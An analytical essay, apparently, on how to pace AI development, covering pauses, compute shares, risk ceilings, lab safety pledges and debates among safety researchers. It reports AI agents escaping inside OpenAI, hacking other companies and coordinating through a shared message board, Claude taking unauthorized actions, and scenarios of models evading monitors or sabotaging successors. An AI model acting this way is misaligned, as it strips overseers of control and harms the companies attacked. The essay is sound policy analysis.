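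A better reply to the argument about hidden failures is that researchers have learned a lot from visible ones. Around 2022, Irving worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. When the team trained it to write poetry too, it still answered questions properly but readily wrote horrible racist poems. The failure was obvious, and Irving says the usual remedy is to change the data or the algorithm.

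Irving's other example is less encouraging. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which two people debated the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who didn't know it. The researchers hoped that honest debaters would have an advantage, because people could then supervise very capable AI systems by making them debate each other. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules one by one, but then dishonest debaters began to win with long, complicated arguments that contained a mistake somewhere. Honest debaters suspected a mistake but couldn't find it, and their opponents could say that a real mistake would be easy to point out. The researchers could see this failure clearly, but Irving says there is still no good solution.

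Both examples come from research projects, where people were looking for problems. The Hugging Face intrusion was a real accident, and it revealed a longer-running failure that OpenAI's supervision had missed. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had been training models for months that could all use what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company discovered this only after the intrusion.

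This involved some luck. Kokotajlo says Hugging Face could tell that the attacker was an AI partly because it worked so fast and partly because it ignored money and went after cybersecurity data. He expects later systems to have longer-term goals than a high test score, which would give them more reason to avoid attention.

Kokotajlo's plan relies on looking for hidden failures before they cause accidents. AI systems from different companies would monitor one another, while other teams would train AIs to evade the monitors and then fix the weaknesses that let them through. He thinks this can work as long as a human expert can still say what the right behavior would have been. The argument about hidden failures is therefore very strong against a society that waits for accidents and then adapts, but weaker against people who deliberately search for failures, at least until AI does work that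 no expert can check.

### Danger inside the company

Even an honest record of AI's effects on the public might come too late. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, and says it would be much better for the world if they automated those jobs last. AI may then transform the work of building more powerful AI before any other profession, while most other workers notice little.

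Christiano thinks there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He told Patel that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it. According to Gibbs, he also described AI going from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Suppose a company fully automated its research in January and had a superintelligence by June. Few laws pass in five months, and the unemployment rate might hardly move. Officials who watched only jobs and laws would see no reason to slow down before June.

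Events at OpenAI in 2026 followed a milder version of this pattern. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, became much more active online in June and hacked other companies in July. The public first heard about it from OpenAI at the end of July, more than two months after it began, and learned in August that it was worse than the company had suggested.

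Hugging Face contained the intrusion before OpenAI traced it, which is a good reason to count security as part of adaptation. But Hugging Face could catch the agents only because they left OpenAI's computers. A model that stayed on those computers and quietly tampered with the training of its successor would never reach another company's defenses.

Someone would have to be inside an AI company to catch danger that arises there. Governments could require AI companies to give inspectors access to unreleased models, and a benchmark based on how well those inspectors could do their job would reflect danger inside a company. This narrow reading of the adaptation benchmark comes close to a safety benchmark. Christiano doubts that risk assessment and governance are mature enough today for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong.

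In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the company Mechanize, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. If that is right, there is more time, and public signs of trouble would be more useful. But Decker also expects the main danger to come from an AI that evades its monitors for long enough to do serious damage, and unemployment figures wouldn't reveal that either. The argument about internal use is still a strong objection to every version of the adaptation benchmark that ignores what happens inside AI companies.

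### Why a steady pace may not be enough

One way to pace AI is to slow it evenly, for example by stretching the progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. This would give society much more time to adjust. But if the most capable systems are ahead of the ones researchers understand, they can stay ahead forever even if progress is slow.

To see why, measure both in generations of models. Suppose the best models are $g_0$ generations ahead of researchers' understanding, capability grows by $c$ generations a year and understanding grows by $u$. After $t$ years the gap is

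$$g(t) = g_0 + (c-u)\,t$$

Say the gap is two generations and researchers need two years to understand each one, so $u = 0.5$. If developers also release one generation every two years, the gap stays at two generations however long everyone waits. If they slow to one every four years, the gap closes after eight years, but in that time they build two more generations that nobody understands when they are released. If they stop completely, the gap closes after four years.

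This is the argument for pausing between generations of AI. Developers would build one, wait until researchers understood it, and then build the next. Kokotajlo expects several pauses on the way to superintelligence, some long enough for developers to restart training with a different design.

An AI model might be much more efficient if it passed its thoughts along as internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, instead of written words. Kokotajlo uses a factor of five as an example. Companies in a race would find such a design hard to refuse, even if it made their models' plans unreadable. A steady speed limit would not remove the temptation unless it covered how companies built their models as well as how fast.

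One objection to stopping is that researchers may need more capable models to make progress on alignment, as Hadshar and Lieberum argued in their case for a gradual takeoff. If so, $u$ in the formula would fall during a halt, perhaps to zero. Kokotajlo partly accepts this, which is why he wants to halt at the level of top experts and not today. He hopes that expert-level AIs, once they are reasonably honest, could do most of the alignment research. That would make the halt useful, but developers would first have to reach that level safely.

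It is also hard to know when to end a halt. But people who continue developing AI have the same problem, because they need to know that it is safe to continue. A halt at least keeps the systems from getting more capable while people argue about whether they are safe.

The most practical objection is that a compute overhang would build up during a halt. Under Plan A, countries would lose the data centers built since the agreement began if it broke down. For instance, the US might build its new data centers in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's without starting a war. The AI Futures Project gives this plan, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

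The formula implies that a steady pace is safe only if it is slower than the growth of understanding and developers don't reach a dangerous level before the gap closes. The argument doesn't require complete stops, although they are simpler than an extremely slow pace. Its weakness is that nobody knows how to measure $u$. Researchers can count generations of models, but they have no agreed way to measure how well they understand one.

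### The view that no pace is safe

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which they helped write, says that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods or understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction.

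They argue that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level, that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and that those goals are very likely to be wrong. They also expect AI to pass the human level quickly. Within a year, AI went from never having won a Go match against a professional to never losing one.

It helps to write down why the pace wouldn't matter. If every new generation of AI has the same chance $p$ of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of surviving $n$ generations is

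$$S = (1-p)^n$$

This formula doesn't include time, so with $p = 10\%$ and seven generations, the chance of survival is about 48% whether the generations arrive over seven months or seventy years. Going slower helps only if people use the time to make $p$ smaller, which retraining accountants wouldn't do. Yudkowsky and Soares think $p$ is close to 1 for the generation that becomes superintelligent, unless somebody finds much better methods first.

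Many people answer that slow progress gives researchers several tries. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier argued that if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal". *Contra Collier on IABIED* disputes this. Defenders of the book distinguish between the period when people can learn from a failure and the period when a failure kills them. They argue that even if AI improves smoothly, some system will be the first that could defeat humanity, and all the earlier evidence will come from systems too weak to do so.

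*Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares this to Mars Observer, a space probe that cost $813 million. Its controllers lost contact after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers had tested the parts on Earth, but they couldn't fully reproduce eleven months in space. They could build another probe, but nobody could try again after a takeover.

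Irving makes a similar point about today's safety research. In 2018 or 2019, he and Amodei disagreed about whether a well-behaved model would stay that way as it became more capable. Amodei thought it would, but Irving expected something to change as AI passed the human level. He still does, because none of the data comes from AI above that level.

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with nuclear reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings them more money, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows where it is. The non-review replies that experience with AI so far doesn't look like this.

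The lack of a catastrophe from less capable AI systems is weak evidence about the most capable ones, so the review can't refute the book just by pointing to experience so far. Still, engineers have got some difficult first attempts right. To show that extinction is the expected outcome, Yudkowsky and Soares also need their much more controversial claim that the AI's goals will almost certainly be wrong. Kokotajlo shares many of their fears but thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time.

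The narrower claim that slowness alone doesn't make AI safe still holds, and it still damages the adaptation benchmark. If developers use the same methods at the end of a slowdown as at the beginning, they will mostly have postponed the danger.

### Irving's call for labs to stop alone

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50%. This rough figure reflects several basic disagreements about AI safety that he doesn't expect anyone to settle before it is too late to change course. He thinks the danger is already high enough that individual companies should stop research on making AI more capable, even if their rivals continue.

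In June 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours that it would be hard for one company to slow down alone. By August, after the Hugging Face intrusion, he argued in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes that continuing was irrational. He denied that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma.

The disagreement is partly about numbers. Suppose a company gains $G$ by continuing, and its own research adds $d$ to the probability of a disaster that would cost it $L$. Then continuing makes sense only if

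$$G > d \times L$$

When $d$ is tiny, every company wants to continue and will stop only under an agreement. When $d$ is large enough, stopping is better for a company even if no others stop. Irving says his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August, Mowshowitz accepted the logic but didn't think the danger had reached that point. He was much less sure of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

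Christiano wants at least a partial stop. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". One of his reasons is that if a company built a superintelligence and then delayed using it, somebody might steal it, and the delay would achieve little.

The blogger Scott Alexander opposes stopping unilaterally. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes his alternative, in which the more responsible companies stay as far ahead as they can, then use their lead to make their most powerful AI safer before releasing it. Decker agrees that safety work needs a lead, and he expects that if the leading companies paused now, their rivals would catch up and everyone would take more risks. *Contra Scott on SURA* replies that Alexander's plan is in practice the same as that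 of people who openly want to dominate, because both groups think they are the good guys and should therefore go faster.

Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. A company could announce a pause, define it in its own terms and start training again if nobody followed. It wouldn't have to fire its researchers, because they could work on alignment or products instead. This answers much of Decker's objection, since a company that resumed after a few months would lose only part of its lead. Such a pause could also help society adapt, because the company would keep improving products based on its existing models, and the public could get used to them while the company wasn't training more capable ones.

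It is less clear whether rivals would follow. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a mathematical model of two competing firms whose research could cause a disaster that permanently wipes out the profits of both. If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, they always stop eventually, but each would prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. A company that paused and let outsiders check would remove its rival's reason to wait, which supports Irving. The model also explains why no company has wanted to go first. However, it includes only two firms, while an American lab would have to consider several competitors at home and others in China.

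## Letting safety evidence set the pace

If no AI company can count on its rivals to stop when it does, a government could slow them all down together. Someone would then have to decide what the companies must achieve before speeding up again. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice, but expects governments to try it anyway, probably in a flawed form unless someone works out a better one first.

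In August 2026, about a week after the open letter, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for slowing AI down: a temporary pause, fixed shares of computing power, a minimum age for the models that companies use in AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would start with the pause because it is the simplest. It would then use either the fixed shares or the age rule, but not both, and work toward the ceiling, which it thinks is the best option and the hardest to run. All four are meant to reduce existential risk, the chance that AI kills everyone or permanently takes power from humanity. The proposal mentions job loss and social disruption only in a footnote, as other reasons someone might want to slow AI down.

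### A pause and fixed shares of computing power

The pause would bar companies from improving their best models, including the ones they use only internally. A government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers, which would leave none for training.

Companies could still stockpile training data during the pause, and their engineers could keep finding cheaper ways to run models. The pause would also stop safety experiments that need a lot of computing power. The government could exempt those experiments, but inspectors would then have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable, and most projects probably involve both. The group therefore treats the pause as a stopgap.

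Under the fixed shares, a company would use, for example, at least 70% of its computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving about 5% for making its models more capable. Auditors with deep access to the company would check the figures and have to watch for evasion. A company could let an outside firm use its model to produce training data, count that as serving a customer, and then buy the data back. To prevent this, the group would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

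The rule for safety research is meant to avoid arguments about what counts as safety by requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used the safety share to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work and give the benefits to its competitors. But a company that has to publish its code might keep its best code out of the experiments, which would make the research less informative about its real models. The group would start with a share of 5%, adjust the publication rules until the research was useful, and only then raise the share to 25%. Because computing power is a poor measure of capability, the group also wants the government to test models directly and tighten the shares if the models improve too fast.

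Larsen and Dean give an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Under a looser version of their plan, capabilities research would fall to 19% and customers would get 51%. They hope a stricter cap would gain a year, but they think even that is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to negotiate something more durable.

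A constant share also gains most of its time too early, by slowing companies down while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra months near the end of takeoff, when a mistake would be more dangerous and the AIs could help more with alignment research.

### Older models for AI research

The age rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. It is better at slowing the end of takeoff because it has a much bigger effect when AI research speeds itself up. When AI improves slowly, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule has little effect.

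In the earlier example of halving waits, any number of generations could arrive within twelve months. Under the rule, the model the company finishes in month 6 can't help with research until month 15, so the company keeps working at its old speed and has only two new generations by month 12.

Skeptics might find the rule easier to accept because, if they are right that AI won't speed up research much, the rule will hardly affect anyone.

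Shorter waits have smaller effects. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants in law would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, though these estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks if the company kept to it throughout takeoff.

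A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post thought it would be hard to say when a model's training ends. Companies often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, so they could dispute the date. The commenter also worried that more capable models would accumulate without anyone learning from real use whether they were aligned. Auditors would also find it hard to decide whether a model that fixes a bug in a company's code is helping with AI research.

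Neither the fixed shares nor the age rule requires any evidence that AI is safe. A company that understood its models well would have to wait as long as a reckless one. The reckless company could obey every rule and still train a deceptive model with its last 5% of computing power. These limits give people time to work on safety, but they don't make faster progress depend on the results.

### A ceiling on risk

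The AI Futures Project calls the pace of AI an "imperfect proxy" for what it cares about, a good future without an existential catastrophe. If a company catches its model trying to pass its own aims to the next model, going more slowly would probably help, but the company should take that model out of use until researchers know how to deal with the problem. A speed limit wouldn't require that. It could also hold back a company with a strong safety case, and so delay AIs that might help with safety research.

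Under the ceiling, a government would appoint several independent assessors and give them the same access that a company's employees have. Each assessor would estimate the risk from the company's work over a coming period. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require the average to stay below a limit.

Companies could decide for themselves how to stay below the limit. They might agree on a design that was ten times less efficient but safer, or put one person in charge of withdrawing internal models that behave badly. They would need plans for a training run that produced a more capable model than expected. The limit would also give them a reason to reject neuralese, since a model whose reasoning nobody can read should get a higher risk estimate.

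The group illustrates the limit with made-up but serious numbers. It supposes that a full-speed takeoff, from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, would last 18 months and carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. A good risk ceiling could cut this to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. With three companies at the frontier, the ceiling for each would be a risk of roughly 1% a month.

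To check this, count the months separately for each company. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and people have to survive all of them. If the risks are independent, the chance of a takeover is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{3\times 18} = 1-0.99^{54} \approx 0.42$$

or about 42%. The same sum turns the full-speed figure of 75% into about 2.5% per company per month, so each company would have to cut its monthly risk by 60%.

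A monthly limit would presumably make takeoff longer than the 18 months it would last at full speed. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted. If American companies used all of that time, takeoff might last 30 months, and they would run the monthly risk for longer.

| Risk per company per month | Total risk over 18 months | Total risk over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
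| 2.5% | 75% | 90% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9% |

At 1% a month, the longer takeoff is more dangerous than the shorter one. Keeping the total at 40% over 30 months would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%. A government could avoid the problem by capping each company's total risk over the whole takeoff, although assessors would then have to forecast much further ahead. The total also depends on whether the companies would fail independently. If one flaw would cause a disaster at all three or at none, a monthly risk of 1% adds up to only about 17% over 18 months.

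The group itself calls a limit of 1% a month enormously high. It compares this with the US Federal Aviation Administration's limit of a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A month has about 730 hours, so 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit. If three AI companies each met the aviation limit for 18 months, the total risk would be about 1 in 25,000. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Nick Reese, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said people don't tolerate crashes of commercial airliners but do tolerate significant AI failures.

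If anything, the comparison understates the risk from AI, because an airline crash doesn't end civilization. Aviation engineers can also estimate risk from a long record of flights and failed parts. No such record exists for AI takeoffs, so an assessor's 1% would be a judgment and could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The 40% limit on takeover risk is the group's guess at the best the US could do alone without falling behind China, and nobody claims that it is safe. The limit would get stricter if China adopted similar rules. In this example, people choose how much danger to accept based on competition, and use safety evidence only to check whether a company is within the limit.

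### What became of the companies' promises

AI companies once promised something like this voluntarily. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of dangerous capability with safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Meta and OpenAI made similar pledges in 2025. Meta said it would stop development if an AI reached a critical level of risk that the company could not reduce, and OpenAI said it would halt at its own critical threshold until strong safeguards were ready.

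These policies had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says its own policy pushed it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It switched the filters on in May 2025. But in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause.

One reason was that the thresholds turned out to be blurry. Anthropic's models had learned enough biology to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end.

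The other reasons were external. Governments had done little, and some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company. RAND, a research organization, had described a level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers, but judged it not yet achievable. An executive said it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

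Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold is AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. Once AI reaches it, Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals and that even a major state couldn't use or steal them to cause a catastrophe, and outside bodies should judge whether that argument is good enough. This standard is mostly advice to the industry. Anthropic's own commitments are weaker and include security research, detailed logs of its AI development, tests of Claude's behavior, and regular risk reports with at least one outside reviewer.

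The pledges at other companies were not much firmer in practice. In August 2026, after the July intrusion, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and told them to keep their word and pause. Days earlier, as Mowshowitz notes, OpenAI had declared that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold. It locked the model down and took extra precautions, but it didn't want an extended pause. OpenAI had promised to halt only until its safeguards were strong enough, and it was the judge of that, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that it had broken its promise.

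Anthropic, which no longer had a promise to keep, did stop some of its work. It paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions, as Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, reported on September 1. Then in November it delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had at the time. Amodei added that no particular incident was behind the decision. The delay may grow if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the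 release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in releasing models, but the passage from Amodei is about pretraining.)

This is a real example of a company making its pace depend on safety, though the practical effect was probably small. In Lifland's model, the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, though Lifland thinks the true figure is a little higher. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a bigger sacrifice than waiting.

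*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei now wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is close to Anthropic's 2023 promise, except that it would bind every company. That would deal with the competitors who made the promise so hard to keep, but the thresholds would be no clearer.

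Anthropic also seems to doubt that blocking dangerous models is enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes an October roadmap in which the company planned a separate policy on how fast AI research itself should go.

### Rules that rest on agreement

In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, from September 2026, five legislators from New York, Illinois and California called on all frontier labs to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The labs would negotiate a joint promise instead of making separate ones, and third parties would be able to verify that they kept it. This cooperation would last until progress on alignment and safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems.

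The lawmakers turned to the companies because they expected AI to move faster than governments could act, but they did not mean this to replace legislation. They asked for AI development to wait for alignment, even though they know better than most how long a law takes. Someone who believed in an adaptation benchmark might have asked for it to wait until the law caught up.

The lawmakers' condition would be hard to apply, however. A lab can show that its new model is better at programming and that its researchers have found a better way to detect lies. There is no common unit for judging whether one kind of progress has overtaken the other, and the lawmakers didn't propose one.

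Competition law is another obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Samuel Hammond suggests a narrow exemption under the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the government organize industry for national security. The companies would form a consortium that paid for independent tests, collected incident reports and enforced coordinated delays.

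The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

The second condition, public support, is separate from safety. Scientists might agree that a superintelligence would do as its owners told it, while most people still objected because they expected to lose their jobs or their political influence. The public might also be enthusiastic about a system that experts thought would kill them. Requiring both conditions means that meeting one can't make up for failing the other. But public support is a rough measure of adaptation, because people could welcome superintelligence before their courts or hospitals were ready for it.

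The condition about scientists is very demanding. Irving doesn't expect experts to settle their basic disagreements about AI safety in time, and if he is right, the ban would last indefinitely. Supporters could reply that if experts can't agree whether a machine will kill everyone, that is a good reason not to build it. Still, this condition is far stricter than the risk ceiling. The AI Futures Project's example ceiling would let companies continue with a 40% chance of takeover, which scientists would not broadly agree is safe.

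### When nobody can measure alignment

Westover (2026) argues against relying on safety cases for now in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which had appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog by the end of November. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on their own judgment while companies and politicians pressed them to let AI progress continue. Westover thinks companies would probably go on as dangerously as before, but with a stamp of approval.

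For example, suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is about 1.5%, so under a 1% limit the company has to stop. If the government replaces the most worried assessor with someone who also says 0.5%, the average falls to about 0.4%, and the company can carry on even though the model hasn't changed. Disagreements this large are realistic, given how far apart Christiano and Decker are. METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, despite having had unusual access to the company.

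Westover also thinks that safety cases would lead companies to slow down too late. A driver heading for a cliff shouldn't wait until the edge is near to brake, even with a good idea of where it is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. While a company approaches the dangerous level, thieves could steal its methods and build the dangerous model themselves. Other countries also have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas they can see what a company gives up by slowing down now.

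Some of this criticism applies only to rules that block the deployment of dangerous models, which are Westover's main target. Under the AI Futures Project's broader August proposal, assessors would look at everything a company does, so they could in principle count poor security as a risk. But assessing a whole company is harder than assessing one model, and it makes the shortage of good evidence worse.

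People who want safety to decide the pace don't trust current safety measurements. For now, Westover would therefore use limits that don't measure safety and need less judgment. Companies might have to wait six months before using a new model in AI research, or cut their spending on such research to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026, or to nothing. Meanwhile, researchers would try to turn risk assessment into a proper science.

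Assessment can still be useful. Mowshowitz found the risk ceiling the most interesting of the four options despite its difficulty. Lifland still wants governments to be able to block models, and expects bitter disputes over these decisions but thinks leaving them to the companies would be worse. A very bad test result can be informative even when a good one isn't. For example, if assessors catch a model sabotaging its successor, they can tell the company to stop using the saboteur even if the science of assessment is immature.

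A monthly ceiling on risk could also lead companies to work on the wrong safety problems. A company near the limit would fund better monitoring because it reduces this month's risk. Research that might explain in two years how a superintelligence forms its goals would not. The AI Futures Project concedes that its ceiling may give companies too little reason to do such research. Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of computing power for safety would help, which is a good reason to keep that rule even after assessors have started work.

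A government could also use the assessments for its own ends, being hard on companies it dislikes and lenient with friendly ones, and nobody could prove that the assessors' judgment was biased. A cap on computing power is cruder, but it applies to everyone, and an official who ignores a violation leaves clearer evidence.

Assessors also need a legal right of access to AI companies. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post objected that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it just when the findings could cost it money. Another replied that bank examiners have access by law and can arrive unannounced. A third guessed that a similar law for AI would take four to six years to go from first draft to enforceable rules, and someone else answered that Congress has passed emergency bills within days. They could both be right, because a law can pass within a week,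 before there are trained inspectors to enforce it.

The ceiling on risk tracks the danger from AI more closely than the other options, but it also requires the most from institutions. It needs assessors who understand the newest systems and can give unwelcome answers without losing their jobs, and a government willing to stop a very profitable company based on their estimate. Without these, a country would probably be safer with a blunt limit on computing power.

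## The reply that alignment depends on institutions

Defenders of the adaptation benchmark can reply that alignment depends on competent institutions. An alignment method protects people only if companies, governments and research groups fund it, check whether it worked on a particular model, and keep the model out of use if it didn't. If these institutions fall far behind AI, society could lose control of it even after researchers have found a good method.

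Suppose a researcher invents a test that catches models hiding their aims, but a full run takes two months and a tenth of a company's computing power. If the company is in a close race, it might cut the test to a week. If it runs the full test and the model fails, its managers have to tell investors that a finished product won't ship, while a rival without such a test ships one. The researcher has solved a hard technical problem, but whether anyone is safer depends on the managers. Under this kind of pressure, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause.

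### Carlsmith's three factors

In the essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates how hard the alignment problem is (the problem profile) from how well civilization can respond to it (the competence profile). Depending on its competence, a civilization might survive a hard version of the problem or fail at an easy one.

Carlsmith divides competence into three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer AI development and hold it back when safety requires it.

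Safety progress is the most technical of them. It includes better ways to shape a model's motivations and to limit what it can do if it misbehaves. Carlsmith also counts hardening the wider world, so Altman's example of patching a power plant would qualify. Institutions fund this work, but a small team could come up with the decisive idea.

Risk evaluation needs technical skill too, since somebody has to design the tests. But an evaluator also needs access to the model and the freedom to report bad news, which only a company or a government can grant. Capability restraint is almost entirely institutional. Any engineer can switch off a training run, and the difficulty lies in getting people to do it when they have strong reasons to continue. Restraint gets less attention than it should, perhaps because it is less like science. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*,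 takes it up in detail only in the tenth essay of his series. (He works at Anthropic but writes for himself.)

A simple formula shows how the factors depend on one another. Let $q$ be the chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned, $e$ the chance that evaluators notice in time, and $a$ the chance that somebody then stops the model. The chance that a dangerous model gets through is

$$q\,(1 - e\,a)$$

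If $q = 30\%$ and evaluation and action each work half the time ($e = a = 50\%$), the chance is 22.5%. Better alignment research that halves $q$ would cut it to about 11%. Raising both $e$ and $a$ to 90% would cut it to about 6% without any improvement in the models. But if evaluators notice 90% of dangerous models and somebody acts on only 10% of their warnings, the chance is still 27%.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the reply is right and where it fails. If a model can fool every test, $e$ is close to zero, and the chance stays near 30% however willing the government is to act, because institutions can't act on a danger that nobody knows how to detect. In that case, only safety progress or not building the model would help.

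### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has given numerical estimates of how much institutions might matter. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five situations that differ in political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to reduce risk. More political will brings more lead time, the time a developer or country can spend on safety before a rival catches up.

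| Plan | Political will | Lead time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong international agreement and invest heavily in safety | About 10 years |
| B | No such agreement, but the US government treats the risk as a top priority | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Little help from government, but the leading company will spend its lead on safety | 1 to 9 months |
| D | The leading company isn't very concerned, but a small group of its staff is | Almost none |
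| E | Hardly anyone at the company works on the problem | Almost none |

Greenblatt estimates a 7% risk of AI takeover under Plan A and a 75% risk under Plan E. Plan E is not really a plan, since the main thing to do in that situation is create more political will.

These estimates are one researcher's judgments, and there is no record of past takeovers to check them against. Their ordering follows almost automatically from the definitions, because anyone who thinks that time and effort help will give Plan A the lowest risk. Greenblatt's forecast on an easier question was also too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By November, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

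The estimates can still show how an informed technical researcher sees the problem. Greenblatt thinks a takeover is about eleven times as likely in the worst of these situations as in the best. A skeptic who found both figures far too high might accept a large ratio between them. But the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of good institutions, because Plan A also includes ten years and a great deal of money. And a 7% chance of takeover after a decade of international cooperation is terrible, so even very good institutions wouldn't eliminate the technical problem.

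Plans A and B depend on the will of governments. Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D, which depend mostly on the will of AI companies' staff and leaders. None of the five plans requires firms to retrain their workers first. Defenders of a broad adaptation benchmark would have to show that a society in turmoil is less able to reach Plan A or B, which may be true but is a separate argument.

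### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR spent much of 2026 checking Anthropic's claims about risk, so its work is a good test of how far outside oversight has come.

On August 14, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. A summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also found a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

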